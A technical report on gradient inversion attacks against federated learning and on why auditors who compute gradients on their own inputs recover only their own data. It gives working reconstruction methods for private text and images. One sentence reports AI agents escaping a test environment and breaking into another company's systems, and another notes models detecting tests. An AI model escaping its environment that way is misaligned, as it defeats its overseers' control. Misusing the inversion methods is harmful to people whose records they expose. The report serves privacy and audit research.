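# Gradient inversion attacks and auditors who compute gradients on their own inputs

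## Background on gradients, federated learning and audits

Gradient inversion attacks recover private training examples from gradients, the lists of numbers used to adjust a neural network as it learns from those examples. Researchers developed the attacks against federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals, phones or banks train a shared model by sending a central server gradients instead of their records. Researchers have shown that under favourable conditions the server can reconstruct a patient's scan from the gradient a hospital computed on it, although sharing only gradients had seemed to keep the records private.

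Auditors of AI models now have uses for gradients too. An auditor here is someone independent of the developer who tests a model for dangerous capabilities, hidden behaviours or weak safeguards. If a server can rebuild a scan from a gradient, giving an auditor gradients might also expose the developer's training data. The risk depends largely on whose examples were used to compute the gradient. A federated server receives gradients computed on data it has never seen, whereas an auditor usually computes gradients on examples it wrote or picked itself.

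### How a model learns from gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input x, such as a chest scan, and computes an output, such as the probability of pneumonia. A loss function compares that output with the correct label y and returns a number, the loss, which is high when the network is badly wrong. For a language model, the input is text and the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

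A gradient is a list of derivatives. This report discusses two kinds. The *parameter gradient* is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. It has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The *input gradient* is the derivative of the loss, or of some output, with respect to the input. For an image, it has one entry per pixel value. For text, it has one entry per coordinate of the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens inside the model.

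The parameter gradient and the input gradient are both often called just "the gradient", but they carry different information. Suppose a very small network predicts w·x, a weighted sum of the input's features, and the loss is the squared error (w·x − y)². The parameter gradient is then 2(w·x − y)x, which is the input multiplied by a number. The input gradient is 2(w·x − y)w, which is the weights multiplied by the same number. Unless the error is zero, someone with the parameter gradient can recover the input up to scale, and someone with the input gradient can recover the weights up to scale. Both relations still exist in deep networks, but they are much more complicated.

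To train the model, the developer draws a *batch* of examples, averages their parameter gradients, and moves the weights a little way against the average. That is one training step. In its plainest form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/B) Σᵢ ∇w L(wₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights at step t, B for the number of examples in the batch, and ∇w L for the parameter gradient of one example. The sum runs over the batch, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. A parameter gradient computed on the developer's own data during training is a *training gradient*. Developers normally discard each one immediately after applying it.

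Some traces of the gradients survive training. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training, which developers keep to recover from a crash or compare versions. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint from a later one gives the *checkpoint difference*, the sum of every update between them. The *optimizer state* is another trace. Developers train most large models with Adam or one of its relatives instead of plain SGD, and Adam stores two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second to decide how far to move each weight. A developer who wants to resume an interrupted run has to save these averages along with the weights.

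### Federated learning

In federated learning, the *clients* hold the data and a *server* coordinates the training. At the start of each round, the server sends the current weights to some or all of the clients. Each client uses them to compute a result on its own examples and sends that result back. The server then combines the results into new weights for the next round. The clients' examples, such as scans or text messages, stay with them, but the server has both the weights it sent out and the results computed with them.

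Under FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client computes one parameter gradient at the weights it received and returns it to the server. The server averages the gradients, weighting each by its client's number of examples, and takes a single step. The arithmetic exactly matches ordinary training on the pooled data. For example, if one hospital contributes 30 scans and another 10, the gradient over all 40 is three quarters of the first hospital's gradient plus one quarter of the second's. The drawback is traffic, since every participating client must send a message as large as the model at every training step.

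FedAvg (federated averaging) reduces traffic by having each client take several SGD steps on its own data before sending a message. The client returns only the net result, either as new weights or as the change from the old ones. For example, a hospital with 600 scans that trains in batches of 20 and passes over its data five times takes 150 local steps and sends one message. The net change is the sum of 150 updates, each computed at slightly different weights, and the server never receives them separately. With a single local step, the two methods are equivalent, because the change in weights is the negative gradient times the learning rate. A FedAvg message has the same form as a checkpoint difference, which is the weights after some training minus the weights before it.

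### What auditors do with gradients

Auditors most often use input gradients for attribution, which means finding the parts of an input that drove an output. The auditor computes the gradient of the output with respect to an example input and looks for the pixels or tokens with the largest entries. A saliency map displays these entries over an image. It can show, for example, that a model for reading X-rays responds to a hospital's stamp in the corner of the film. The method is fallible because a gradient describes only how very small changes to the input would affect the output.

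In adversarial search, the auditor uses the input gradient to change the input. The auditor might start with a request that a language model refuses, compute how the probability of a forbidden answer varies with each token's embedding, swap in tokens expected to raise that probability, and repeat. Someone without gradients has to find such prompts by trial and error. The auditor can also search over the model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes between input and output. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), such interventions can help uncover dangerous capabilities that input-output testing misses entirely.

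Auditors can also use gradients to look for backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. One way is to search for a small pattern that pushes many unrelated inputs towards the same output when added to them. If a suspiciously small pattern works, it may be the trigger or something near it. Charnock and colleagues count backdoors among the faults that are very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset.

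Fine-tuning tests rely on parameter gradients. The auditor uses its own examples to train the model further and see whether a capability that safety training suppressed comes back after a few hundred steps. An auditor who controls the loss function can aim the test more precisely, for example by rewarding answers to hazardous chemistry questions while penalising any other change in behaviour.

In all these uses, the auditor supplies the examples: the X-ray, the refused request, the ordinary images with a candidate trigger, and the fine-tuning set. These are *auditor-chosen inputs*, and the auditor knows them in full, including their labels.

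### Levels of access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on the access the developer grants. Charnock and colleagues divide model access into three levels.

With *black-box* access, the auditor sends queries and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This level can also include "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests, and the option to switch off safety filters. *Grey-box* access adds limited access to the model's internals (the probabilities it gives each possible next token, its input embeddings and some activations) and the ability to fine-tune it on custom data. Only *white-box* access includes gradients. It gives the auditor full access to them, as well as to activations and token scores, and lets the auditor alter the model's internal states and fine-tune it with a custom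 loss function.

This scheme puts checkpoints in the black-box row because the auditor there may sample text from earlier versions of the model but does not receive their weights. It therefore cannot subtract one version's weights from another's. Fine-tuning on custom data is in the grey-box row. The developer's machines compute parameter gradients on the auditor's examples and apply them to the model. The auditor sees only how the altered model behaves, so an audit can depend on gradients that the auditor never receives.

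Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with information and time into three access levels. The levels are meant to make the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice more specific, since it calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. AL1 provides black-box access with minimal information for at least 20 business days. AL2 provides grey-box access and fuller information. AL3 provides white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training datasets and more than 20 business days. An auditor at AL3 would therefore learn a fair amount about the training data from the developer, regardless of what the gradients leaked. Charnock and colleagues associate gradients with a different risk, that an evaluator might reverse-engineer the model.

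### The access auditors get

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute gradients on any input without permission. For closed models, outside testers depend on the access the developer grants. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that, as of late 2025, the deepest access OpenAI had granted its outside testers was a query interface to a model without safety filters, or to a helpful-only or base model. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access, with anything deeper "highly limited". Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, but they worked from public documents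 and could have missed a private arrangement.

Outside evaluators gained more access to AI models during 2026, though mostly not to gradients. In February and March, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Researchers had less access when they investigated an accident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

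Calls for white-box access often focus on activations. Apollo Research, an evaluator, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, sometimes without writing so in their chain of thought, and that outsiders need activations to catch this. Its recommended minimum for outside evaluators includes activations and fine-tuning but not gradients. Apollo also wants external evaluators to have access equivalent to whatever a developer's in-house evaluators used. That could include gradients, since Apollo notes that the EU Code lists activations, gradients and token scores, "as appropriate", for in-house evaluators. Goyal and colleagues measured how much three kinds of audit, including lie detection in four language models, improve as access deepens from outputs through token scores to hidden layers. They did not include gradients,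 so their experiments leave open what gradients would add.

The largest change came in the autumn, when heads of frontier AI companies committed to *embedded assessments*. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes these as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its first four assessors. OpenAI's terms allow assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs (quoted at length in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

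Each arrangement is narrower than that list suggests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI has promised them selected training checkpoints and relevant training data. METR may sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, but does not list activations or gradients. Goodfire, which will analyse model internals, is the most likely of the four to handle gradients, though OpenAI's description does not mention them. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers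 worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the programme far narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Access to checkpoints and data probably matters more for the exposure of training data than the other items in these agreements. An assessor who may read part of the training set has no need to reconstruct that part. An assessor who receives the weights of successive checkpoints, rather than only permission to sample from them, has a record of training on examples it may never have seen. Its position is then closer to that of a federated server than to that of an auditor working on a finished model. The table below compares the two settings in their ordinary form, in which the auditor has received no such material.

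| | Federated learning | Audit of a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the input? | The client | The auditor |
| Who knows the input? | The client alone | The auditor, and the developer if its machines run the computation |
| Who sees the gradient? | The client and the server | The auditor, and the developer if its machines run the computation |
| What is secret? | The client's examples, from the server | The developer's training data and often its weights, from the auditor |

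## How gradient inversion recovers another party's examples

A model with a single neuron can show how a gradient reveals a private example. The neuron computes a weighted sum of two features and adds a *bias*, a constant that training also adjusts. Its weights are (0.5, 1), its bias is 0, and the loss is ½(prediction − y)². A client holds the private input x = (3, −1) with the label y = 2. The prediction is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5, so the error, prediction minus label, is −1.5. The gradient for the weights is the error times the input, (−4.5, 1.5), and the gradient for the bias is the error itself, −1.5. The client sends these three numbers to the server, but not x or y.

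The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets (3, −1), the private input. It has the weights, so it can now compute the prediction, 0.5, and subtract the error to get the label, 2.

Without the bias, the server could recover x only up to scale, because every nonzero multiple of (−4.5, 1.5) gives the same weight gradient when paired with the right label. For instance, the input (−4.5, 1.5) with the label −1.75 has the same weight gradient as the client's example.

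### Closed-form recovery from a linear layer

The same division works inside much larger networks. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs and adds its own bias. The derivative of the loss with respect to neuron j's sum is the neuron's *error signal*, δⱼ, which corresponds to the −1.5 above. If the layer's input is h, then by the chain rule the gradient is δⱼh for neuron j's weights and δⱼ for its bias, so dividing the first by the second gives h. The later layers and the loss function affect only δⱼ, which cancels.

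*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that an earlier system for collaborative training could leak local data to a passive attacker, who follows the protocol and only reads what it receives. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers the input to a fully connected layer with biases, wherever the layer sits in the network, as long as some neuron in the layer has a nonzero error signal. If all the earlier layers are also fully connected, the gradient uniquely determines the network's input.

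A neuron's error signal can be zero even when the prediction is wrong. Many networks pass each neuron's sum through ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. When the sum is negative, a small change to the neuron's weights does not affect the output, so its gradient is zero and the attacker has nothing to divide. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) explains that a neuron leaks only the inputs that activate it. This is a weak obstacle for a single example, because the attacker needs just one active neuron.

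Convolutional layers are a bigger obstacle. Most image classifiers begin with these layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the image. Division at the first fully connected layer then gives only the features that the convolutional layers extracted, so the attacker still has to recover the pixels. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, work back to them one layer at a time. They first multiply the fully connected layer's weights by its error signals to get the derivative of the loss with respect to the features. Next they carry that derivative back through the activation function, using the slope calculated from its output (for ReLU, 1 where the output is positive and 0 elsewhere). The convolutional layer's weight gradient then gives linear equations for the layer's input. Solving them recovers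 the features one layer further back, and the process repeats until it reaches the image. Earlier closed-form methods needed activation functions that the attacker could invert, which ruled out ReLU.

Labels are often easier to recover than inputs. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker can determine the true label of a single example from its gradient in any classifier trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The error signal for each class is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if the class is correct. Only the correct class has a negative error signal, so the attacker can identify the label from the signs.

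Division is less useful when the client averages gradients over a batch. Suppose the client in the opening example adds a second input, (1, 2), also labeled 2.

| | Input | Prediction | Error | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (3, −1) | 0.5 | −1.5 | (−4.5, 1.5) | −1.5 |
| Second example | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| Average sent to the server | | | | (−2, 1.25) | −0.5 |

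The server now gets (4, −2.5), which is 1.5 times the first input minus 0.5 times the second. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the ratio is always an affine combination of the layer's inputs, a weighted sum whose coefficients add up to 1. Each coefficient is one example's share of the neuron's total error signal, and it can be negative.

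The mixture still narrows down what the private inputs could be. The point (4, −2.5) lies on the straight line through the two private inputs, and in a wider layer every neuron with a nonzero bias gradient gives another point on that line. Two different points determine the line, but not where the private inputs are on it. With B examples, the line becomes a flat surface of at most B − 1 dimensions. For a small batch of images with thousands of pixels, that excludes almost every possible image. Bouros and Liavas use the surface to restrict a search for the inputs. They can usually also work out the batch size from the number of independent directions in the layer's weight gradient, if the gradients contain no noise.

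### Gradient matching

Another approach is to guess the example, compute the gradient it would have produced, and keep improving the guess. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced this attack, and much of the later work on images builds on it. It has four steps:

1. The attacker fills a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′ with random numbers.
2. It computes the parameter gradient of the dummy example, using the same model and weights as the client.
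3. It measures the squared distance between the dummy gradient and the client's gradient.
4. It changes x′ and y′ slightly to reduce that distance, and returns to step 2.

In ordinary training the data stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the data change.

In the one-neuron example, the server might start with the guess x′ = (1, 1), y′ = 0. This guess gives a gradient of (1.5, 1.5) for the weights and 1.5 for the bias, which is a squared distance of 45 from the gradient the client sent. A better guess, x′ = (2, −1) with y′ = 1, reduces the distance to 6.75, and only the client's own example reduces it to zero.

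To choose each change, the attacker needs the derivative of the distance with respect to the dummy input. The distance already contains a derivative of the loss, so the model has to be twice differentiable. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the smooth sigmoid function in ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, and removed its strides (the steps by which convolutional layers skip pixels). They tested the attack on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects, and faces. After up to 1,200 iterations, the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels. On pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03 on all four datasets, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method that generated lookalike images.

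For text, the attack searched over embeddings and then replaced each recovered vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary. With the language model BERT and three sentences from a conference website, the dummy text began as gibberish and was close to the original by the thirtieth iteration. The weights were freshly initialised and the sentences were short, which favoured the attack. On images, the attack worked only for batches of up to eight and resolutions of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

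The basic objective has hardly changed. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) still defines the attack as finding the x′ that minimises ‖∇w L(w, x′) − g‖², where g is the observed gradient. Later versions mostly add information about what a realistic input looks like. Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since natural images are mostly smooth. Other attacks search only among images that a pretrained generative model can produce.

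*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, to correct the attack's typical mistakes. The server collects a surrogate dataset resembling the client's, such as public photographs of other people if the task is face recognition. It computes updates on these images, runs the attack on the updates, and pairs each blurry reconstruction with its original. The server already has these images and inverts their gradients only to learn what the attack's errors look like. The diffusion model learns from the pairs to turn reconstructions into clean images, and the server then uses it in attacks on the real client. This raised perceptual similarity to the private originals by up to 46% on DreamSim, a measure designed to track human judgement.

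Such aids also make the results harder to interpret. Some of the detail in a realistic face might come from the public photographs, and Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theoretical guarantee that a reconstruction matches the client's data. The search can also stop at a wrong answer, so a failed attack does not show that the gradient was safe to share.

### The span test for text

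Both methods are harder to use on language models. A transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, applies each of its linear layers to every token in a text, so the gradient from even one sentence mixes many inputs. Many of these layers also have no bias, so there is no bias gradient to divide by. Tokens are discrete, which makes it hard to improve a guess by small steps. But the vocabulary is fixed, so an attacker with a test that works on one token at a time can try every token in turn.

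*DAGER* (2024) introduced such a test. A transformer's attention layers, which let tokens draw on information from other tokens, begin by multiplying each token's vector by several weight matrices. One of these is the query matrix W_Q. Let Z be the table of vectors entering the layer, with one row per token, and let Q = ZW_Q. The gradient is then

∂L/∂W_Q = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

The second factor holds the error signals, again with one row per token. Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the token vectors, so it lies in their *span*, the set of all such sums.

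Suppose the client's text has two tokens, represented by the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Every column of the gradient lies in the plane containing these two vectors and the origin. The server can compute that plane from the gradient without knowing either vector. It then checks whether the vector for each token in the vocabulary lies in the plane. The vector (1, 0, 0) does not, so the server rules out the token it represents.

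*DAGER* proves that the gradient's columns and the token vectors have the same span under two conditions. The batch must contain fewer tokens than the hidden dimension, which is the number of coordinates in each token vector, and the rows of error signals must be linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. A random vector then has probability zero of lying in the span, so false matches are unlikely. If the batch has too many tokens, the span fills the whole space and every candidate vector lies in it. The second condition fails in next-token prediction because the last token of a text has no next token to predict and so no error signal, and the attack cannot recover that token.

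The test at the first layer finds which tokens occur, and in some models their positions, but the attack needs the second attention layer to sort them into sentences. In models that generate text, such as GPT-2, a token's vector at the second layer depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can build sentences one token at a time. It starts with a possible first token, adds each candidate for the second, runs each pair through the first layer, and tests the result against the second layer's gradient. It keeps the pairs that pass and extends them in the same way. In models such as BERT, each vector depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences, and the search quickly becomes very large.

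In one test on GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768, the batch contained 32 texts with 391 tokens in total. DAGER used the first layer to cut the candidates for an opening token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second layer to narrow them to exactly the 32 correct ones. It also perfectly recovered a 512-token extract from a European human rights case, while LAMP, an earlier attack based on gradient matching, recovered about 10% of the words. On Llama 2 7B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, DAGER recovered batches of up to 128 short texts almost perfectly. Larger models can leak more per gradient because it takes more tokens to fill the span of their gradients.

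Computed vectors never lie exactly in a span, so DAGER accepts any token whose distance from the span is below a threshold. This is its weak point, because a little noise can push every correct token above the threshold. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the spans but drops the threshold. It starts from random vectors and adjusts them to reduce their distance from the spans at all of the first 15 layers at once. Only at the end does it replace each vector with the closest token in the vocabulary. It rescales the vectors before measuring the distance, since otherwise the search could bring the distance to zero by shrinking the vectors to zero.

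Kalikman and colleagues compared the two attacks on Gemma 3 4B, using single passages of 16 tokens. They scored each attack with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between recovered and original tokens.

| Standard deviation of the noise added to each gradient entry | DAGER | TIGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 |

None of these noise levels would have much effect on the model's accuracy, which hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01 when Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with noisy gradients. Rounding the gradients affected the attacks much as noise did. With batches of four passages, storing the gradients in a common 16-bit format lowered TIGER's score from 99.1 to 94.5 and DAGER's to zero. *DAGER* itself reports scores above 99 for Llama 3 models at 16-bit precision, but those tests used different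 models and thresholds.

TIGER also attacks BERT-style models, by adjusting all the tokens in a batch at once. On EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns texts into vectors, it scored 90.8 for a single 16-token passage, against 9.8 for LAMP. Here the attack needs an extra term that rewards the recovered vectors for covering the whole span. Without it, several reconstructions tend to converge on the same passage. Noise also does more damage than on Gemma. The smallest amount in the table cuts the score for a single passage to 48.1. The limit on length still applies, because TIGER's signal fades as the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension.

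### When one gradient determines the batch

A failed attack could mean that the gradient does not contain the examples or that the search was too weak to find them. Wang, Lee and Lei (2023) ruled out the first explanation for one class of networks. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, they proved that a single gradient, taken at suitable random weights, is enough to recover every input and label in a small batch without prior knowledge of the data.

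The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. The server gives the hidden neurons random weights and makes all the output weights equal. The inputs must be linearly independent, and the batch size can be at most roughly the fourth root of the number of input features. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, so the batch could hold around 20 photographs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The hidden layer must have at least about as many neurons as there are features, and the reconstruction error shrinks as the layer gets wider. The theorem also assumes unit-length inputs and labels of ±1, but only to keep the statement simple.

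Recovering the inputs requires an activation function that is neither linear nor quadratic. Common activations such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh meet this requirement. In a linear network, the gradient depends on the inputs only through Σ rᵢxᵢ, the sum of the inputs weighted by their errors rᵢ. Different batches can have the same sum, and no algorithm could tell those batches apart from the gradient. A quadratic activation also reveals the sum of the products of every pair of features within each input, but this still does not determine the individual inputs.

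In the proof, every hidden neuron acts as a random measurement of the batch. The gradient for neuron j's output weight is Σ rᵢσ(wⱼ·xᵢ), where σ is the activation function and wⱼ the neuron's random weights. With enough neurons, the server can combine these measurements to estimate the products of every three features in an input, added up over the batch as a weighted sum. These triple products determine the inputs' directions if the inputs are linearly independent, whereas many batches can share the same pairwise products. For ReLU, where the triple products cancel out, Wang and colleagues use products of four features.

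The attack can recover examples from an untrained network with random weights, because the examples leak through the gradient computed on them. It therefore does not depend on *memorisation*, in which a model's weights retain information about particular training examples.

The result does not apply to transformers or to the weights of an ordinary trained model. Wang and colleagues extend it to deeper networks, but only by having the server set the early layers to pass the input through unchanged. They also point out that gradient matching is NP-complete in general, even for one example, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their main experiments used synthetic data and batches of two.

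### Servers that change the weights

A federated server sends out the weights, so it can tamper with them. An *active attacker* alters the model's weights or architecture so that the returned gradients leak more. The simplest approach is to separate the gradients of individual examples that a batch mixes together.

For the two inputs in the table, (3, −1) and (1, 2), the average gradient gave the server the useless point (4, −2.5). Suppose the server adds a ReLU neuron with weights (1, 0) and bias −2. The neuron's sum is 3 − 2 = 1 for the first input and 1 − 2 = −1 for the second. Only the first input activates it, so the second contributes nothing to its gradient. If the error signal is not zero, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives exactly (3, −1), even though the client averaged over both examples.

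The server does not know beforehand which weights and biases will separate the examples. But a layer can contain thousands of neurons, and the server can make each one activate on a different set of inputs. Any neuron that only one example activates will expose that example. Bouros and Liavas describe several attacks of this kind, including one that lets the server verify that it has isolated a single record.

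Active attacks can extract far more than passive ones, but a client that inspects the model may notice a strange layer or weights that do not look trained. A passive server gives the client nothing to notice, because it only analyzes messages it was supposed to receive, after receiving them. Kalikman et al. and Carletti et al. both regard the passive server as the more realistic threat.

### What the attacker has to know

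In all these attacks, the attacker has a gradient and knows the weights used to compute it, but does not have the examples. Eltaras and colleagues describe their passive server this way, and the other attacks involve more information. For instance, TIGER needs the batch size and the length of each text, while Carletti and colleagues' server also knows the image resolution, the learning rate and the number of local training steps.

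The attacker needs the weights because it has to reproduce part of the client's computation. Gradient matching uses them to compute the dummy gradient, and the span test uses them to turn candidate tokens into vectors. Simple division can find a layer's input without the weights, but the attacker needs them to get from that input to the label or back through earlier layers.

An attack can tolerate some error in the weights. Under FedAvg, the client computes most of its gradients at weights the server never sees. *DAGER* tested this on GPT-2 with a client that made ten passes over 16 film reviews in batches of four. The server received only the total change in the weights after those 40 steps, but the attack still scored about 95 on ROUGE-1. The score fell to 84 with a learning rate five times higher, which moved the weights further from the ones the server had sent.

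Attackers differ more in what they know about the data. Eltaras and colleagues' server does not know what kind of data to expect, whereas Carletti and colleagues' server has its surrogate dataset, which does not have to include any of the client's images. The server can learn what faces generally look like from public photographs, but it needs the client's gradient to find out whose faces are in the client's data.

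## Why inverting a gradient returns only what the auditor supplied

Suppose the neuron from the opening example, with weights (0.5, 1) and bias 0, is a developer's finished model, and an auditor is allowed to request its gradients. The auditor picks the input x = (1, 2) and the target y = 0. The prediction is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, so the error is also 2.5, and the auditor receives a gradient of (2.5, 5) for the weights and 2.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (1, 2), which is the input the auditor supplied.

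The division works as well as it did for the federated server. The only number new to the auditor is the error, 2.5. Because the target was 0, the error equals the prediction, so the auditor knows that w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 2.5. This is a fact about the weights, and for a single neuron the auditor could have learned it by asking for the prediction.

Some privacy audits do this on a larger scale. In *Towards auditing gradient privacy risks in image reconstruction attacks*, by Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), an auditor samples images from a public dataset, computes a gradient on each one, and reconstructs the images by gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the mean squared error fell from 1.43 to 0.0001 within 150 iterations. The auditor already had the originals, and needed them to measure the error. The network had random weights, so the reconstructions could not have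 drawn on any training data. The procedure is useful for estimating how well a server could reconstruct a client's images from the same network's gradients, but it does not measure how much of a developer's training data an auditor could recover.

### What the argument assumes

The same thing happens in a network of any size, provided that four conditions hold:

1. The auditor knows the whole input and the whole target.
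2. The weights stay fixed while the auditor asks its questions.
3. The loss uses no data except the auditor's.
4. The answer depends on the developer's training data only through the weights.

The gradient is then a function of the auditor's x, the auditor's y and the weights θ. For gradient matching, *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) calls the unknown input x₀ and the attacker's reconstruction x*. Here the auditor supplied x₀, so it can set x* = x₀ and the distance between the gradients is zero before the search begins. A search from a random start might stop at some other input, but that would be an incorrect reconstruction of the auditor's own example, not somebody else's record.

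Even a perfect inversion of an auditor's gradient recovers nothing private, because it returns only the input the auditor supplied. A large batch or an architecture that makes inversion difficult may protect a federated client only until someone invents a stronger attack. With an auditor's gradient, a stronger attack would only recover the auditor's input more accurately.

Each condition rules out something that could happen in a real audit. A developer that puts a hidden system prompt before the auditor's text breaks the first. If the developer keeps training the model between two identical queries, the change in the answer reflects that training. Fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples is harmless here, because the new weights depend only on the old weights and those examples. An interface that returned Adam's update instead of the raw gradient would break the fourth condition, because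 Adam's running averages come from earlier training gradients.

The third condition is easy to break by accident. Developers sometimes mix old training examples into a fine-tuning run so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. Suppose the developer adds one private example, the input (3, −1) with the label 2, to the auditor's batch and returns the average gradient.

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
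|---|---|---|
| Auditor's example | (2.5, 5) | 2.5 |
| Developer's example | (−4.5, 1.5) | −1.5 |
| Average sent to the auditor | (−1, 3.25) | 0.5 |

The auditor already has the gradient of its own example from the earlier query. It doubles the average and subtracts its own gradient, which leaves (−4.5, 1.5) and −1.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (3, −1), the developer's private input. When the batch contains one example the auditor did not supply, the auditor is in the same position as a federated server, but its task is easier because it knows the rest of the batch.

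### The argument in terms of information

So far the argument covers only inversion. A more general version covers anything the auditor might do with the answers. Let D be the developer's training data, which the auditor does not know, and let A be the transcript of the audit, meaning every query and every answer. The four conditions make these a *Markov chain*:

D → θ → A

The arrows mean that the training data D affect the transcript A only through the weights θ. Once θ is fixed, changing D would not change A.

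The *mutual information* I(X; Y) measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. Its usual unit is the bit, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. For any Markov chain, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(D; A) ≤ I(D; θ)

In words, the transcript cannot reveal more about the training data than the weights do.

Suppose there are four equally likely training sets, so identifying the right one takes two bits. Sets 1 and 2 produce one set of weights, and sets 3 and 4 produce another. The weights then reveal one bit, namely which pair contains the right set. No query can distinguish set 1 from set 2, because both produce the same model. An auditor learns nothing if the two possible models give identical outputs on every query it makes.

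Many auditors already hold the weights, for instance because they downloaded an open-weight model. For them the result is stronger:

I(D; A | θ) = 0

The vertical bar means "given". An auditor who has θ learns nothing more about D from the transcript, because the auditor could have computed every answer on their own machine.

Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, use the same inequality to study what a published model reveals about a single record. They let T be 1 if the record was in the training set and 0 if it was not. Whatever method an attacker applies to the final weights, its result cannot contain more information about T than those weights do. They then follow the information back through training, one step at a time, and arrive at

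I(T; θ_final) ≤ Σᵢ I(T; ĝᵢ | θᵢ)

Here θ_final is the finished weights, θᵢ is the weights at step i, and ĝᵢ is the average gradient of that step's batch. The sum runs over all the training steps, so everything the finished weights reveal about the record entered through training gradients. Some of this information is lost because each step adds an update to the weights, and the two can't be recovered from their sum alone. The auditor of a finished model sees only what remains after this loss, unlike someone who sees the training gradients themselves.

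The bound on the auditor does not protect a federated client. The client's secret is the batch X on which it computes the current gradient g, and X enters g directly instead of through the weights θ. Wang, Lee and Lei proved that a gradient taken at suitable random weights can determine a small batch completely. In the first round of training the weights are random, so I(X; θ) = 0, and the gradient would reveal nothing about the batch if X could affect it only through θ.

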